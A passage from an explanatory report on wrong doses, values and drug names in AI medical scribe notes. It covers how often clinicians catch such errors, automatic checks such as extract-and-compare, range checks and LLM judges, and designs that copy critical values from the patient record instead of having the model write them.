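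O'Kane and colleagues cite the most favourable figure, a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review of notes made with speech recognition. These numbers match Zhou's for dictated notes, where transcriptionists working from the recordings did most of the correcting and doctors then removed about half of the remaining errors. They are therefore much better evidence for checking a draft against the audio than for having a busy doctor read it.

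Evidence from a scribe vendor suggests that clinicians catch few of these errors. Bergman and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, studied 385 paired consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer flagged about four times as many AI notes as unaided clinicians did. If every automated flag was a real error, the clinicians found at most about a quarter of the affected notes, even though their task was to look for errors. Some of the flags were probably false or trivial, so the true share would be higher.

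Careful review also takes up time that scribes are meant to save. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At 20 patients a day, that is an hour and a half. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own, based on an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. A clinic that expects both the full time saving and a thorough check is probably getting less of one than it expects.

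The table applies three catch rates to the earlier range of 3% to 20% of drafts with a wrong dose or measured value, assuming one wrong value per affected draft.

| Share of errors the signer catches | Signed notes with a wrong value, per 1,000 (low estimate) | Signed notes with a wrong value, per 1,000 (high estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| One third, as in Biro's simulation | 20 | 133 |
| Half, as for doctors signing dictated notes | 15 | 100 |
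| Five sixths, as in Seoul | 5 | 33 |

All three rates are for other kinds of error or document. An altered dose may well be harder to catch than an invented splint, so the last row may be too optimistic about altered doses.

No published study appears to have measured what share of altered doses, test results or drug names in AI notes clinicians catch before signing in ordinary practice. Fox and colleagues propose testing this by having clinicians review the notes from their audit, whose errors are already known, at a realistic speed. That would be a good start, but most reviewers would not have been at the consultations and so could not check the notes against memory. A study in a working clinic would need the recording, draft and signed note of each visit, and many products delete the recording.

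Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should also follow errors after a clinician signs the note, into later notes, referrals, orders and AI summaries. They want to know whether the information was still correct when reused, whether anyone corrected it and whether it affected the patient's care. This would distinguish a wrong dose that a pharmacist corrects the next day from one that stays on the medication list for years.

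## Which automatic checks catch a wrong number or drug name?

Software can compare every note with its source, including the last note of a long clinic, which a doctor may only skim. The usefulness of such a check depends on its sensitivity, the share of real errors it flags, and its precision, the share of its flags that are real errors. A check that flags every note has perfect sensitivity, but someone must still review every note.

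### Extract and compare

The most direct check turns the source and the note into two lists of values and compares the lists. For medication lines, the steps are:

1. Extract each drug in the transcript with its strength, unit, route, frequency and duration, and record whether the doctor made it optional.
2. Extract the same fields from the draft, without using the transcript.
3. Convert both lists to standard forms. RxNorm, a US catalogue of drug names, links brands to their ingredients, and UCUM, a standard code for units, allows grams to become milligrams.
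4. Pair the entries for the same drug.
5. Flag every field that differs within a pair, and every entry that has no partner.

Suppose the transcript of the invented rash consultation has "hydroxyzine, twenty-five milligrams by mouth every six hours if the itching is bad, for five days", and the draft has "Atarax 0.25 g PO q6h for 5 days". Atarax is a brand of hydroxyzine, and "PO" and "q6h" are standard abbreviations.

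| Field | Transcript, converted | Draft, converted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | hydroxyzine | hydroxyzine | Match |
| Strength and unit | 25 mg | 250 mg | Flag |
| Route | oral | oral | Match |
| Frequency | up to 4 a day | 4 a day | Match |
| As needed | yes | no | Flag |
| Duration | 5 days | 5 days | Match |

Conversion prevents a false alarm about the brand name and reveals a tenfold error hidden by the change of unit. If the draft had hydralazine instead, the check would find an unmatched entry in each list. Omissions and fabrications also appear as unmatched entries. The same steps work for the five parts of a test result.

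Extraction can go wrong before anything is compared. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) describes a discharge medication listed as calcium "500 mg (1,250 mg)". The tablet contains 1,250 mg of calcium carbonate, which supplies 500 mg of calcium, but the language model that extracted the line recorded 1,250 mg as the dose. If a doctor had said "calcium 500 mg", this mistake would make a checker flag a correct note. When a line gave no strength, one of the clinicians reviewing the extractions routinely marked it as ambiguous while others approved it, so a checker also needs a rule for blank fields.

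An automatic check can confuse two drugs when one name contains the other. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) tested programs that performed medical calculations. One program searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone" and so treated the two steroids as the same drug. A checker with this fault would accept a note that confused them. Searching for the longest names first would prevent this error.

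An automatic check has to compare units as well as numbers. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of language model errors in medical calculations, gives the example of a creatinine result, a measure of kidney function, of 134 micromoles per litre entered in a formula that expects milligrams per decilitre, where the correct input is about 1.5. A checker that compared only the numbers would accept "134 mg/dL" in a note. To convert between moles and grams, a checker also has to identify the substance, because creatinine and glucose have different conversion factors.

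A patient's dose may combine tablets of different strengths. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a system flagged a patient's 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, as duplicates and recommended stopping one. The patient needed both to reach 3.75 mg a day, which no single tablet provides. The system also recommended a 6 mg perindopril tablet, which does not exist, for another patient who took 2 mg and 4 mg tablets.

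Comparing total daily doses avoids this false alarm. It also catches the error in the paracetamol note, which left out the word "two" and so halved the daily maximum. A field-by-field check could miss that error. The comparison works only if the extraction step captures the number of tablets.

A note's numbers can also be checked against each other. *Customizing Open Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction* (2025) describes a rule that flags a prescription if its total quantity is smaller than its daily quantity. The same software calculates how long a supply lasts by dividing the total by the daily quantity. Twenty tablets at four a day last five days, so a draft with those quantities and a 15-day duration would be inconsistent.

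Information is harder to extract from conversations than from records. A doctor might mention last year's 50 mg, consider 100 mg and settle on 25 mg, and the software has to identify the final dose. If it uses a language model for this step, the model may make the same mistake as the scribe.

### Range checks

A range check compares each value with fixed limits, such as the largest usual dose of a drug or the possible range of body temperatures. If the limit for a single adult dose of hydroxyzine were 100 mg, the check would flag 250 mg but accept 50 mg in place of 25 mg. It would also flag the home temperature of 13.7°C but accept an HbA1c of 7.0% in place of 7.7%. Narrower limits would not catch the errors it accepts, because both the wrong and the right values are common.

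Range checks also miss some tenfold errors. Ten milligrams of morphine is an ordinary adult dose, so a range check would accept it in place of 1 mg. A check with only an upper limit misses every underdose. For children, the limit usually depends on weight, so a wrong weight changes it. If a note records a 12 kg child as 21 kg, the largest acceptable dose rises by 75%.

Range checks also need dose limits, which can come from drug labels. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) extracted doses from US labels and found that simple pattern matching misclassified maintenance doses as maximum doses and adult doses as children's doses. In a range check, a maximum that is too low would raise false alarms on valid prescriptions, while an adult limit applied to a child could miss an overdose.

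The researchers reduced these errors by asking a frontier model four separate questions about each extracted dose:

- Does it belong to this drug?
- Is it the complete dose?
- Is it a maximum, a maintenance dose or something else?
- Which patients does it apply to?

The check kept a dose only if all four answers agreed with the extraction. It tested whether the label supported each dose, not whether the dose was clinically right.

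Range checks don't need a source, so unlike comparisons with a transcript, they can catch a dose that the speech recogniser misheard or the doctor misspoke, provided it falls outside the limits.

### Links to the source

Some software links each statement in the note to the passage of the recording that supports it. A doctor who clicks on "250 mg" and hears "twenty-five milligrams" finds the error in seconds instead of searching a 15-minute recording. But someone still has to make each comparison. Assuming a note has 20 critical values and each takes eight seconds to check, a complete check takes 2 minutes 40 seconds, or about 53 minutes for 20 notes, so most doctors would probably open only a few links.

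Language models seem better at finding the relevant passage than at judging it. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 open models on pairs of medical texts that were identical except for one sentence, which was wrong in one version. The models read each text separately, quoted their evidence and decided whether the text contained an error. On the main English test set, among pairs where a model reported an error in both versions, the models had quoted the sentence containing the error from the flawed version in 69% of pairs on average, compared with about 13% for a sentence chosen at random. In 38% of these pairs, they had quoted the relevant sentence in both versions.

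This supports using software to find the passage and leaving the judgement to the doctor. The evidence is indirect, because the models quoted from the text they were checking, not from a separate source.

A link can also give false reassurance. Zhang and Beheshti counted a quotation as correct if it covered at least 60% of the words in the right sentence, which is reasonable for measuring whether a model cited the right place. A scribe that used the same rule to decide whether a source supports a statement would accept "hydroxyzine 50 mg by mouth" as a match for "hydroxyzine 25 mg by mouth", because four of the five words are the same.

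Information left out of the note has no line there to link to the transcript. Software could instead highlight every dose in the transcript that no line of the note links to, so the doctor would see at once that a drug they had discussed was missing.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the source and the note and reports discrepancies. It can check text that does not fit into fields, such as a patient's account of why they stopped a drug. Many companies use LLM judges to evaluate scribes because the judges are cheap enough to run on every note.

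*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic checks on 500 pairs of clinical notes. Clinicians' own notes could not serve as the answer key because all 98 that the team audited differed materially from their transcripts, averaging 7 to 11 discrepancies per note. The researchers therefore listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and planted one error in a copy of each. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact, and in 202 it had an added or altered one.

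The test used eight judges, which differed in three ways. Each judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once, or eight times with the results combined. The measure was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results on 495 of the pairs, first for one answer and then for eight.

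| What the judge checked | Form of answer | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes or no | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Support only | Score | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.55 / 0.58 |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.54 / 0.59 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.59 / 0.63 |

A judge can check a wrong dose against the transcript, but to catch an omission it has to work out what should have been there. The team's own commercial judge was also weaker on omissions, scoring 0.52, compared with 0.89 for added or altered content. Fox and colleagues did not report doses separately, so the figures for altered content are only a guide to how well a judge would catch a wrong number.

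Paired discrimination also overstates how useful a judge would be in a clinic, where it would have only one note and no correct copy to compare it with. On single notes, the best of the eight designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the yes-or-no designs flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

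### Listing the facts first

Detection of omissions improved when the researchers changed the task from "is anything missing?" to a series of smaller questions. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. One model lists the important facts in the transcript without reading the note.
2. Another removes weak or duplicate facts and grades how serious the loss of each remaining fact would be.
3. A judge decides whether each fact is in the note.
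4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The pipeline flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. It also identified the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. Using a single long prompt, in which one model listed the facts and then checked them, flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission but also 6.2% of complete notes, and gave only a score. It cost $0.046 per note, about a tenth of the pipeline's $0.45.

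Most of the improvement came from asking about each fact separately. Giving an ordinary judge the list of facts but asking for one overall score raised its paired discrimination on omissions only from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate answer on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging those answers into one score would hide most of the benefit, because one missing fact out of 38 barely changes an average.

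This suggests checking the note for each exact, complete medication instruction, such as "two 500 mg paracetamol tablets up to four times a day". If the list of facts to check contains only "takes paracetamol", a note that halves the dose would pass.

Other studies also support checking facts individually. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians listed the key facts that a hospital summary should contain, and several models voted on whether each was present. The vote agreed closely with a panel of seven physicians (kappa 0.81). *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) planted increasing numbers of factual errors in non-clinical answers. When a method split each answer into statements and tested each one, its scores fell almost perfectly consistently as errors increased (rank correlation −0.96). The correlation was weaker, at about −0.8, for judges that scored the whole answer.

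Language models may need specific instructions to catch wrong numbers. *NumPert* (2025) altered the numbers in factual claims and asked leading models whether the evidence still supported the claims. Accuracy dropped sharply, and warning the models about altered numbers recovered only part of the loss. The claims were not clinical, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

High agreement with clinicians on overall quality is weaker evidence that an LLM judge catches wrong numbers or drug names. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a judge whose ratings of patient summaries closely matched clinicians' and took 22 seconds per summary instead of about 10 minutes. That could save a lot of time in comparing products, but a summary can be rated highly and still contain a wrong dose.

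### Checking against the patient's record

A checker with access to the patient's record can compare a note with what other staff have written. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) does this for hospital summaries. It splits a summary into statements, searches the record for up to 50 facts relevant to each, and has a language model label the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed, with a reason. In one example, the summary listed worsening septic shock as the reason a patient was on a breathing machine, but the record showed that staff had inserted the tube for a procedure.

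The researchers tested the system on summaries for 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, taking 1,618 hours in total, and their majority view became the reference. HLTH (2026), a healthcare industry outlet, reports that the published version agreed with this reference on 93.2% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%.

That comparison makes the system look better than a clinician partly because the system is compared with a majority view, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, while clinicians are compared with each other. In the earlier preprint, the system's best result of 92.7% was also for whole sentences, on which clinicians agreed 84.7% of the time. On shorter statements with a single claim, the system scored 88.8% and the clinicians 88.5%.

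Overall agreement also depends heavily on the easy cases. In Chung and colleagues' example summary, 27 of 30 statements were supported, so a checker that approved everything would have been right 90% of the time. Agreement among clinicians was far lower, at 34%, on short statements from AI summaries that at least one of them had marked as not supported. This figure is low partly because a single dissenting vote was enough to include a statement.

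The search matters as much as the judge, which may label a correct statement unsupported if the search misses the relevant entry. Agreement on sentences rose from 72.8% with five retrieved facts per statement to 92.7% with 50. Changing how the software dated and ordered the retrieved facts made little difference, and Chung and colleagues suggest that the judge made little use of that information. A checker like this could accept last Tuesday's potassium as today's, because the record contains that value.

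The researchers note that the system also cannot detect omissions and that it treats the record as true, including errors that a later note corrected. It works less well when a note contains new information. Agreement fell to about 79% on summaries written by doctors, even after the researchers merged the two negative labels, because doctors had drawn on conversations and other notes missing from the available record. A visit note is mostly new information, and a drug that a doctor first prescribes during the visit is not yet in the record.

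Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) have since released 13,070 of the labelled statements as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, so other teams can test their own checkers on them. The release also includes the outputs of several newer judge models.

Other checkers compare notes with the record's tables of results and prescriptions. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) describes a model that searches the tables for each value or drug in a note. It labels an item inconsistent if the table has a different value or no entry. Doctors need to tell these apart, because a different potassium result is probably an error, while a missing one may come from another hospital.

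Exact matching also produces many alarms about time. *EHRCon* (2024) found 1,168 inconsistencies between hospital notes and tables, 727 of them in discharge summaries. About 56% concerned time, and 58% of those were differences of exactly one hour, possibly because of the record system. One-hour differences made up about a third of all the inconsistencies. A checker could ignore them, but an hour can matter for a glucose reading taken just before or after a dose of insulin.

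### Errors that several checks miss

Checking a note against the transcript cannot catch a misheard word. If the transcript has "cetirizine" where the speaker said "Cetraben", and the note repeats it, the two agree. Extracting the fields, linking to the transcript and asking a judge all have this limit, so they can find only the errors that the language model introduced when it wrote the note.

The table shows what each check would probably do with five errors, assuming that its steps work as intended.

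| Error | Compare with transcript | Range check | LLM judge with transcript | Checker with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript has 25 mg, note has 250 mg | Flag | Flag | Probably flag | Flag if the drug is on file |
| Transcript has HbA1c 7.7%, note has 7.0% | Flag | Pass | Probably flag | Flag if the result is on file |
| Note leaves out "as needed" | Flag | Pass | Often pass | Pass |
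| Recogniser hears "cetirizine" for "Cetraben" | Pass | Pass | Pass unless the context clashes | Flag if the record contradicts it |
| Doctor says 250 mg but means 25 mg | Pass | Flag | Probably pass | Flag if the drug is on file |

A checker has to use the audio or an independent source, such as the patient's medication list, to find misheard words. Software could run a second speech recogniser on the recording and flag any dose or drug name where the two transcripts differ. This would miss errors that both recognisers make, which are most likely when a rare name sounds like a common one.

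Using two language models has a similar weakness, because they probably learned from much of the same text and may miss the same errors if they read the same transcript with the same instructions. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of their eight designs with a model from Google's Gemini family, it also did well on added and altered content (0.95 and 0.96) but much worse on omissions (0.55 and 0.68). In the census, adding a second model family to the stricter reviewer changed the share of accepted candidates by only one percentage point.

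If two judges each miss 20% of altered values and their misses are independent, both miss 4%, so the second judge catches four fifths of the errors the first one missed. If their misses instead have an assumed correlation of 0.5, the formula used for two nurses checking a dose gives 12% missed by both, and the second judge catches only 40% of the errors the first one missed.

The overlap is greatest when one model does every job, as in the VeriFact preprint, where the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into statements and judged them. In the omission study, the pipeline listed facts with the same model that had built the answer key, so both could miss facts that this model tended to overlook. A simpler method that used a different model to list facts scored about as well, which suggests that the overlap does not explain the result.

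### Benchmarks of error detection

MEDEC is the most widely used benchmark for finding errors in medical text. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, its three tasks are to decide whether a text contains an error, find the sentence with the error, and correct it. Each of MEDEC's 3,848 texts is either correct or has one error that clinically trained annotators planted. Most come from medical exam questions, and 488 are real hospital notes with identifying details removed.

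*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) measured how often models correctly decided whether a text had an error. The table compares the models' results with those of two doctors from the original MEDEC study.

| | Exam-style texts | Real hospital notes | All test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
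| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, optimised instructions | 81.6% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5, standard instructions | 72.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| Grok 4 | 69.4% | 63.7% | 67.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 52.4% | 54.7% |

A checker that called every text wrong would score 51.3%. The researchers had a model review its mistakes on training texts and rewrite the instructions over many rounds. This raised GPT-5's score by almost 12 points, so a vendor's instructions can matter as much as its choice of model. Newer models have replaced all those in the table and may do better.

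Worked examples also help models find errors. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, gave nine models ten solved cases similar to each new text. This cut false alarms by about 15% and raised the share of erroneous sentences the models found by 5% to 10%. With ten random examples, the models found more errors but also gave more false alarms.

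Accuracy can hide a checker that gives nearly the same answer every time. Zhang and Beheshti counted how often a model judged both the correct and the flawed version of a text correctly, which random guessing would achieve for 25% of pairs. Averaged over four test sets in three languages, 13 of their 15 open models did worse than random guessing. Gemma 3 4B flagged 94.2% of the flawed texts but cleared only 7.2% of the correct ones, and it got both right in 4.6% of pairs. GPT-5 mini got both right in 42.3% of pairs on the English test set where they tried it.

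Fox and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran one of their eight designs on 300 MEDEC texts. The judge ranked the flawed version below its corrected one in 83% of pairs, but at a setting that flagged 10% of correct texts, it caught only 51.3% of flawed ones. They also tested the effect of adding a request to check completeness to otherwise identical instructions. Detection rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, but false alarms rose from 52.8% to 72.9%. The judge flagged more texts without getting better at distinguishing flawed texts from correct ones.

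These benchmarks don't test fidelity. MEDEC provides no transcript or record, so a model has to use medical knowledge to decide whether a statement is wrong. It could reasonably object to hydralazine for itching, but if the doctor had said 25 mg of hydroxyzine and the note said 50, it would have no basis for flagging the error, because 50 mg is an acceptable dose. Treatment and drug errors also make up only 15% to 20% of the planted errors, according to Ahmed and colleagues, and most of the rest are management and diagnosis errors.

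*MExAS* (2026), which reused part of MEDEC, discarded 48 of 531 texts because they referred to a figure that was not included. *MedGuards* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, MedErrBench, which has 2,506 texts in English, Chinese and Arabic. Its ten error types include the interpretation of laboratory values, but misreading a correct result is a different error from copying it wrongly.

### False alarms in a clinic day

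Whether doctors keep using a checker depends largely on how many false alarms it raises. The number follows from the number of notes, the share of notes with an error, the sensitivity and the precision:

false alarms = notes × error rate × sensitivity × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

Assume that a doctor writes 20 notes a day, that 5% of drafts contain an altered value, and that the checker has 80% sensitivity and 40% precision. The 5% is within the earlier estimate of 3% to 20%.

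- Drafts with an altered value: 20 × 5% = 1
- Errors caught: 1 × 80% = 0.8
- All flags: 0.8 ÷ 40% = 2
- False alarms: 2 − 0.8 = 1.2

In a five-day week, the doctor would see ten flags, four of them for real errors, and would have to find one more error without a flag. Most doctors could probably tolerate two flags a day.

Precision is not a fixed property of the checker. In this example, it raises a false alarm on 1.2 of the 19 correct notes, or 6.3%. If that rate and the sensitivity stay the same while the scribe changes, the results are:

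| Drafts with an altered value | Errors caught per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 | 1.25 | 11% |
| 3% | 0.48 | 1.23 | 28% |
| 5% | 0.80 | 1.20 | 40% |
| 20% | 3.20 | 1.01 | 76% |

With the best scribe, about eight in nine flags would be false, and the doctor might start dismissing them without reading them. A vendor that quotes a checker's precision should therefore also give the error rate of the notes it tested the checker on.

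False alarms may be much more common on real drafts than on test notes. Fox and colleagues ran their two fact-listing methods on 261 notes from the census without changing the settings. Among the notes in which the earlier review had found no error, the pipeline flagged 22.4% and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. At 19 such notes a day, that is about four alarms from the pipeline and eight from the prompt. Some were probably real omissions that the strict review had set aside. After the researchers reset the prompt's threshold for these notes, it flagged 5.2% of them and caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission.

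Extract-and-compare can also generate many alarms, because it makes a separate decision about every value. With 20 notes a day and 20 critical values in each, it compares 400 pairs a day. If extraction is 99% accurate on each side and the mistakes are independent, about 2% of the pairs would contain a misreading, which gives eight false alarms a day. Reducing that to one would take an accuracy of nearly 99.9%.

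How long a doctor needs to check an alarm depends on what the alarm contains. An alarm that reads "Transcript: 25 mg. Note: 250 mg" and links to the recording takes a few seconds to check. If the alarm gave only a score of 9 out of 10, the doctor would have to reread the whole note.

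## Can critical values be copied from the record instead of written by the model?

Some designs are meant to prevent errors in critical values instead of checking for them after the model has written the note. The model decides where a value belongs, and ordinary software copies it there from the patient's record. Because the model never writes the dose itself, it can't turn 25 mg into 250 mg, but it can still pick the wrong entry.

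### Placeholders

Suppose the invented hydroxyzine prescription is now in the patient's record, and a model drafts a letter to another clinic:

1. Software gives the model the record as labelled fields, such as "hydroxyzine.strength: 25 mg".
2. The model writes "The patient takes hydroxyzine {hydroxyzine.strength} for itching", with the field's name in place of the dose.
3. Software looks up the field and replaces the placeholder with "25 mg".
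4. If no such field exists, the software shows an error where the dose should be.

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, tested this method on basketball reports, which draw many numbers from a long table, much as discharge summaries do. Three of the researchers checked the placeholders in 20 reports and found that GPT-3.5 had chosen the right field 99.8% of the time and GPT-4 99.5%. A simple program that searched the finished text for values from the table and linked each one to its field was right only 35% to 46% of the time, probably because many fields held the same number. A potassium of 4.0 could also match several dates, so it helps if the model names the field as it writes.

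If errors are independent, a note with 20 placeholders would have a 9% chance of containing at least one wrong field at GPT-4's error rate, and a note with 50 would have a 21% chance. Newer models may do better. The researchers also had 60 people look for planted errors in the reports. Those who could see the field behind each number decided 20% faster but were no better at finding the errors.

Placeholders also protect unusual doses. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) cites a study in which a model given an altered drug dose sometimes "corrected" it to a different one. Software that fills a placeholder copies the dose from the record, whether or not it is typical.

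A placeholder can also specify the form of a value. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) includes instructions that forbid a model from typing names, dates, addresses or identifying numbers in synthetic German discharge letters. The model instead specifies the grammatical case for each person's name, and software inserts the name in that form. A clinical system could let the model request a unit in the same way and leave the conversion to software.

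Software should do the other calculations too. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, a model had to work out each patient's age from the dates of birth and discharge, and it got the age wrong in a third of 25 summaries. The researchers suggest calculating the age beforehand and adding it to the model's input.

### Copying whole passages

Copying only a number can leave out something that changes its meaning. A placeholder for "500 mg" would not have prevented the error in the paracetamol note, which omitted the word "two". If software copies the whole medication line, the number of tablets, the frequency and the words "as needed" stay with the dose.

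*Deterministic Quoting*, by Matthew Yeung, describes a way for software that answers questions about documents to copy quotations directly from them. The software splits the documents into short passages and gives each a reference. The model answers in its own words and gives the references of the passages to quote. The software then inserts the original passages on a coloured background and discards any quotations the model typed itself. In a test of 60 questions, none of the quoted text differed from the source. The model's own text contained invented content in 2% of answers, compared with 12% for a standard system. Yeung and his colleagues at Invetech, which designs medical devices, ran the test on their own unpublished questions.

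Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, compared two ways of quoting clinical guidelines. In one, they told the model to copy the relevant sentences exactly. In the other, the model returned only line numbers and software retrieved the lines. On 96 questions about acute care at a London hospital, the retrieved lines contained 94% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 83% for copying. The retrieved text was also longer, averaging 109 words instead of 45.

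The comparison probably favours line numbers, because the researchers built the reference answers by selecting guideline lines. On another hospital trust's guidelines, where clinicians wrote the reference answers in their own words, the scores were closer, at 57% and 53%. These scores measure overall word overlap, so they don't show how often the copying model changed a dose.

Three clinicians reviewed the 96 answers built from line numbers and found no major omissions. However, 28 answers contained unnecessary material, and four were irrelevant to the question even though they were copied word for word from the guideline.

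### Taking the model out of a step

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system at three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University. The nursing software retrieves each patient's data, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drafts the handover section by section. In the original design, the model also listed the vital signs from the past eight hours, but during testing it sometimes added an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The hospitals decided that this part of the handover didn't need a model.

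The team rewrote the instructions to forbid new values and inferences, and required a nurse to review and confirm every handover. The team still judged the risk unacceptable, so the nursing system now displays the recorded vital signs directly. The model continues to summarise radiology and examination reports, where it was found to be more reliable.

The team did not report how often the model invented a temperature or how often nurses noticed, so the decision to display vital signs directly rests on the team's judgement. That decision is sensible because the nursing system already held the temperatures, and the model could only rearrange them or get them wrong. The same argument applies to blood glucose and laboratory results, but the team describes switching to direct display only for vital signs. The published instructions have the model copy glucose and laboratory values and mark abnormal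 laboratory results as high or low, which ordinary software could do by comparing each result with its reference range.

Nurses finished handovers faster with the new system, averaging 1.2 to 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 3.5 to 4.3 minutes in the one month measured beforehand. They edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. The researchers did not classify these edits, so some may have been corrections and others changes of style.

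Hospitals removed a copying step in a similar way before language models existed. Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, studied a hospital as it introduced an electronic medication record with barcode scanning. They found errors in 6.1% of the medication orders that staff transcribed on units without the system, and no transcription errors on units with it.

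Barcode scanning also lets a nurse check a medicine before giving it. Errors in giving medicines, apart from early or late doses, fell from 11.5% to 6.8%, a reduction of about 41%. The system eliminated errors in the step it replaced but only reduced them in the step that nurses still performed. This was a before-and-after study, so other changes on the wards may explain part of the reduction.

### Limiting what a model may write

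Pharmacies retype prescribers' directions in words that patients can follow. Mistakes at this step can be fatal, for example if "once weekly" becomes "once daily" for methotrexate, which can then stop the body making blood cells. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, built a system called MEDIC for Amazon Pharmacy that uses a language model without letting it compose the directions:

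1. Rules put the prescriber's text into a standard format.
2. A small language model picks out the verb, dose, route, frequency and any extra words, such as "for pain".
3. Rules assemble these parts into a sentence, with help from a drug database.
4. Software withholds the sentence if a required part is missing, a part has two values, or something conflicts with the database.

The researchers compared MEDIC on 1,200 prescriptions with a model trained on 1.5 million past examples to write complete directions. Counting only errors that a pharmacist would have had to catch, that model made 1.51 times as many as MEDIC. A general-purpose Claude model made 4.38 times as many as MEDIC, even with ten worked examples in its instructions. One of Claude's errors added an insulin dose at bedtime.

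MEDIC's advantage over the trained model came entirely from the directions it withheld. MEDIC produced a direction for about 80% of prescriptions, and on those the trained model made 42% fewer errors. Across all prescriptions, however, the trained model made 151 errors for every 100 by MEDIC, and 93 of the 151 were on prescriptions for which MEDIC withheld a direction. The trained model was about six times as likely to be wrong on these prescriptions as on the others. Its confidence scores on them were misleadingly high, so they could not have been used to flag the errors.

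Technicians have to type the withheld directions, and the comparison does not count their errors. For dose and frequency errors alone, the difference between MEDIC and the trained model was not statistically significant. After Amazon Pharmacy replaced an older system with MEDIC in live use, the direction errors that pharmacists caught fell by 33%, again in a before-and-after comparison.

Much of the later work on prescriptions has used models to review them. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites studies in which models looked for drug interactions or checked whole prescriptions. In one, by Ong and colleagues, a model and a physician together found more medication errors than either did alone. These systems look for errors already made, while MEDIC's rules prevent some errors from being written.

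### What copying cannot fix

A visit note contains several kinds of value, and software can't copy all of them:

| Value in the note | Where software could copy it from | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | Laboratory system | An old result appears in a sentence about today |
| Drug the patient already takes | Medication list | The list is out of date |
| New prescription | Prescribing system, if the doctor has already entered the order | The doctor typed a different dose from the one they said |
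| Home reading that the patient mentions | Only the recording or transcript | The speech recogniser misheard it |

Doctors often discuss a new drug before they enter the order, so the record doesn't yet contain a dose to copy. A scribe could wait for the order and copy the dose from it, but if the doctor said 25 mg and typed 250 mg, the note would repeat the error. Comparing the order with the transcript would reveal the discrepancy, so copying works best alongside an extract-and-compare check.

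When a value was only spoken, the model could point to words in the transcript, as Ive's line selection does with guidelines. This would prevent the model from turning a spoken HbA1c of 7.7% into 7.0%, but it would preserve the speech recogniser's errors.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues warn that the text around an accurate placeholder can still be wrong. A model might write "potassium has risen to {potassium.latest}" when potassium has fallen, or state a current dose for a drug the doctor has just stopped.

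Solatorio proposes a visible mark for numbers that match the record. The model attaches the identifier of a record entry to each number, and the display software marks the number as verified only if it matches that entry. A hospital could require an exact match for doses, while an economics website might accept rounding. Numbers with no identifier stay unmarked, and the model can't forge the mark because the display software adds it.

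The comparison covers the number and its unit, but not the rest of the sentence. "Today's potassium is 4.0" could therefore receive a mark even if the cited result is from last Tuesday. Solatorio also warns that users may take the mark as proof that the whole statement is right. Software could reduce this risk by inserting the date and time with the value, as in "potassium 4.0 mmol/L (1 December, 08:10)", so that readers can see when a result is old.

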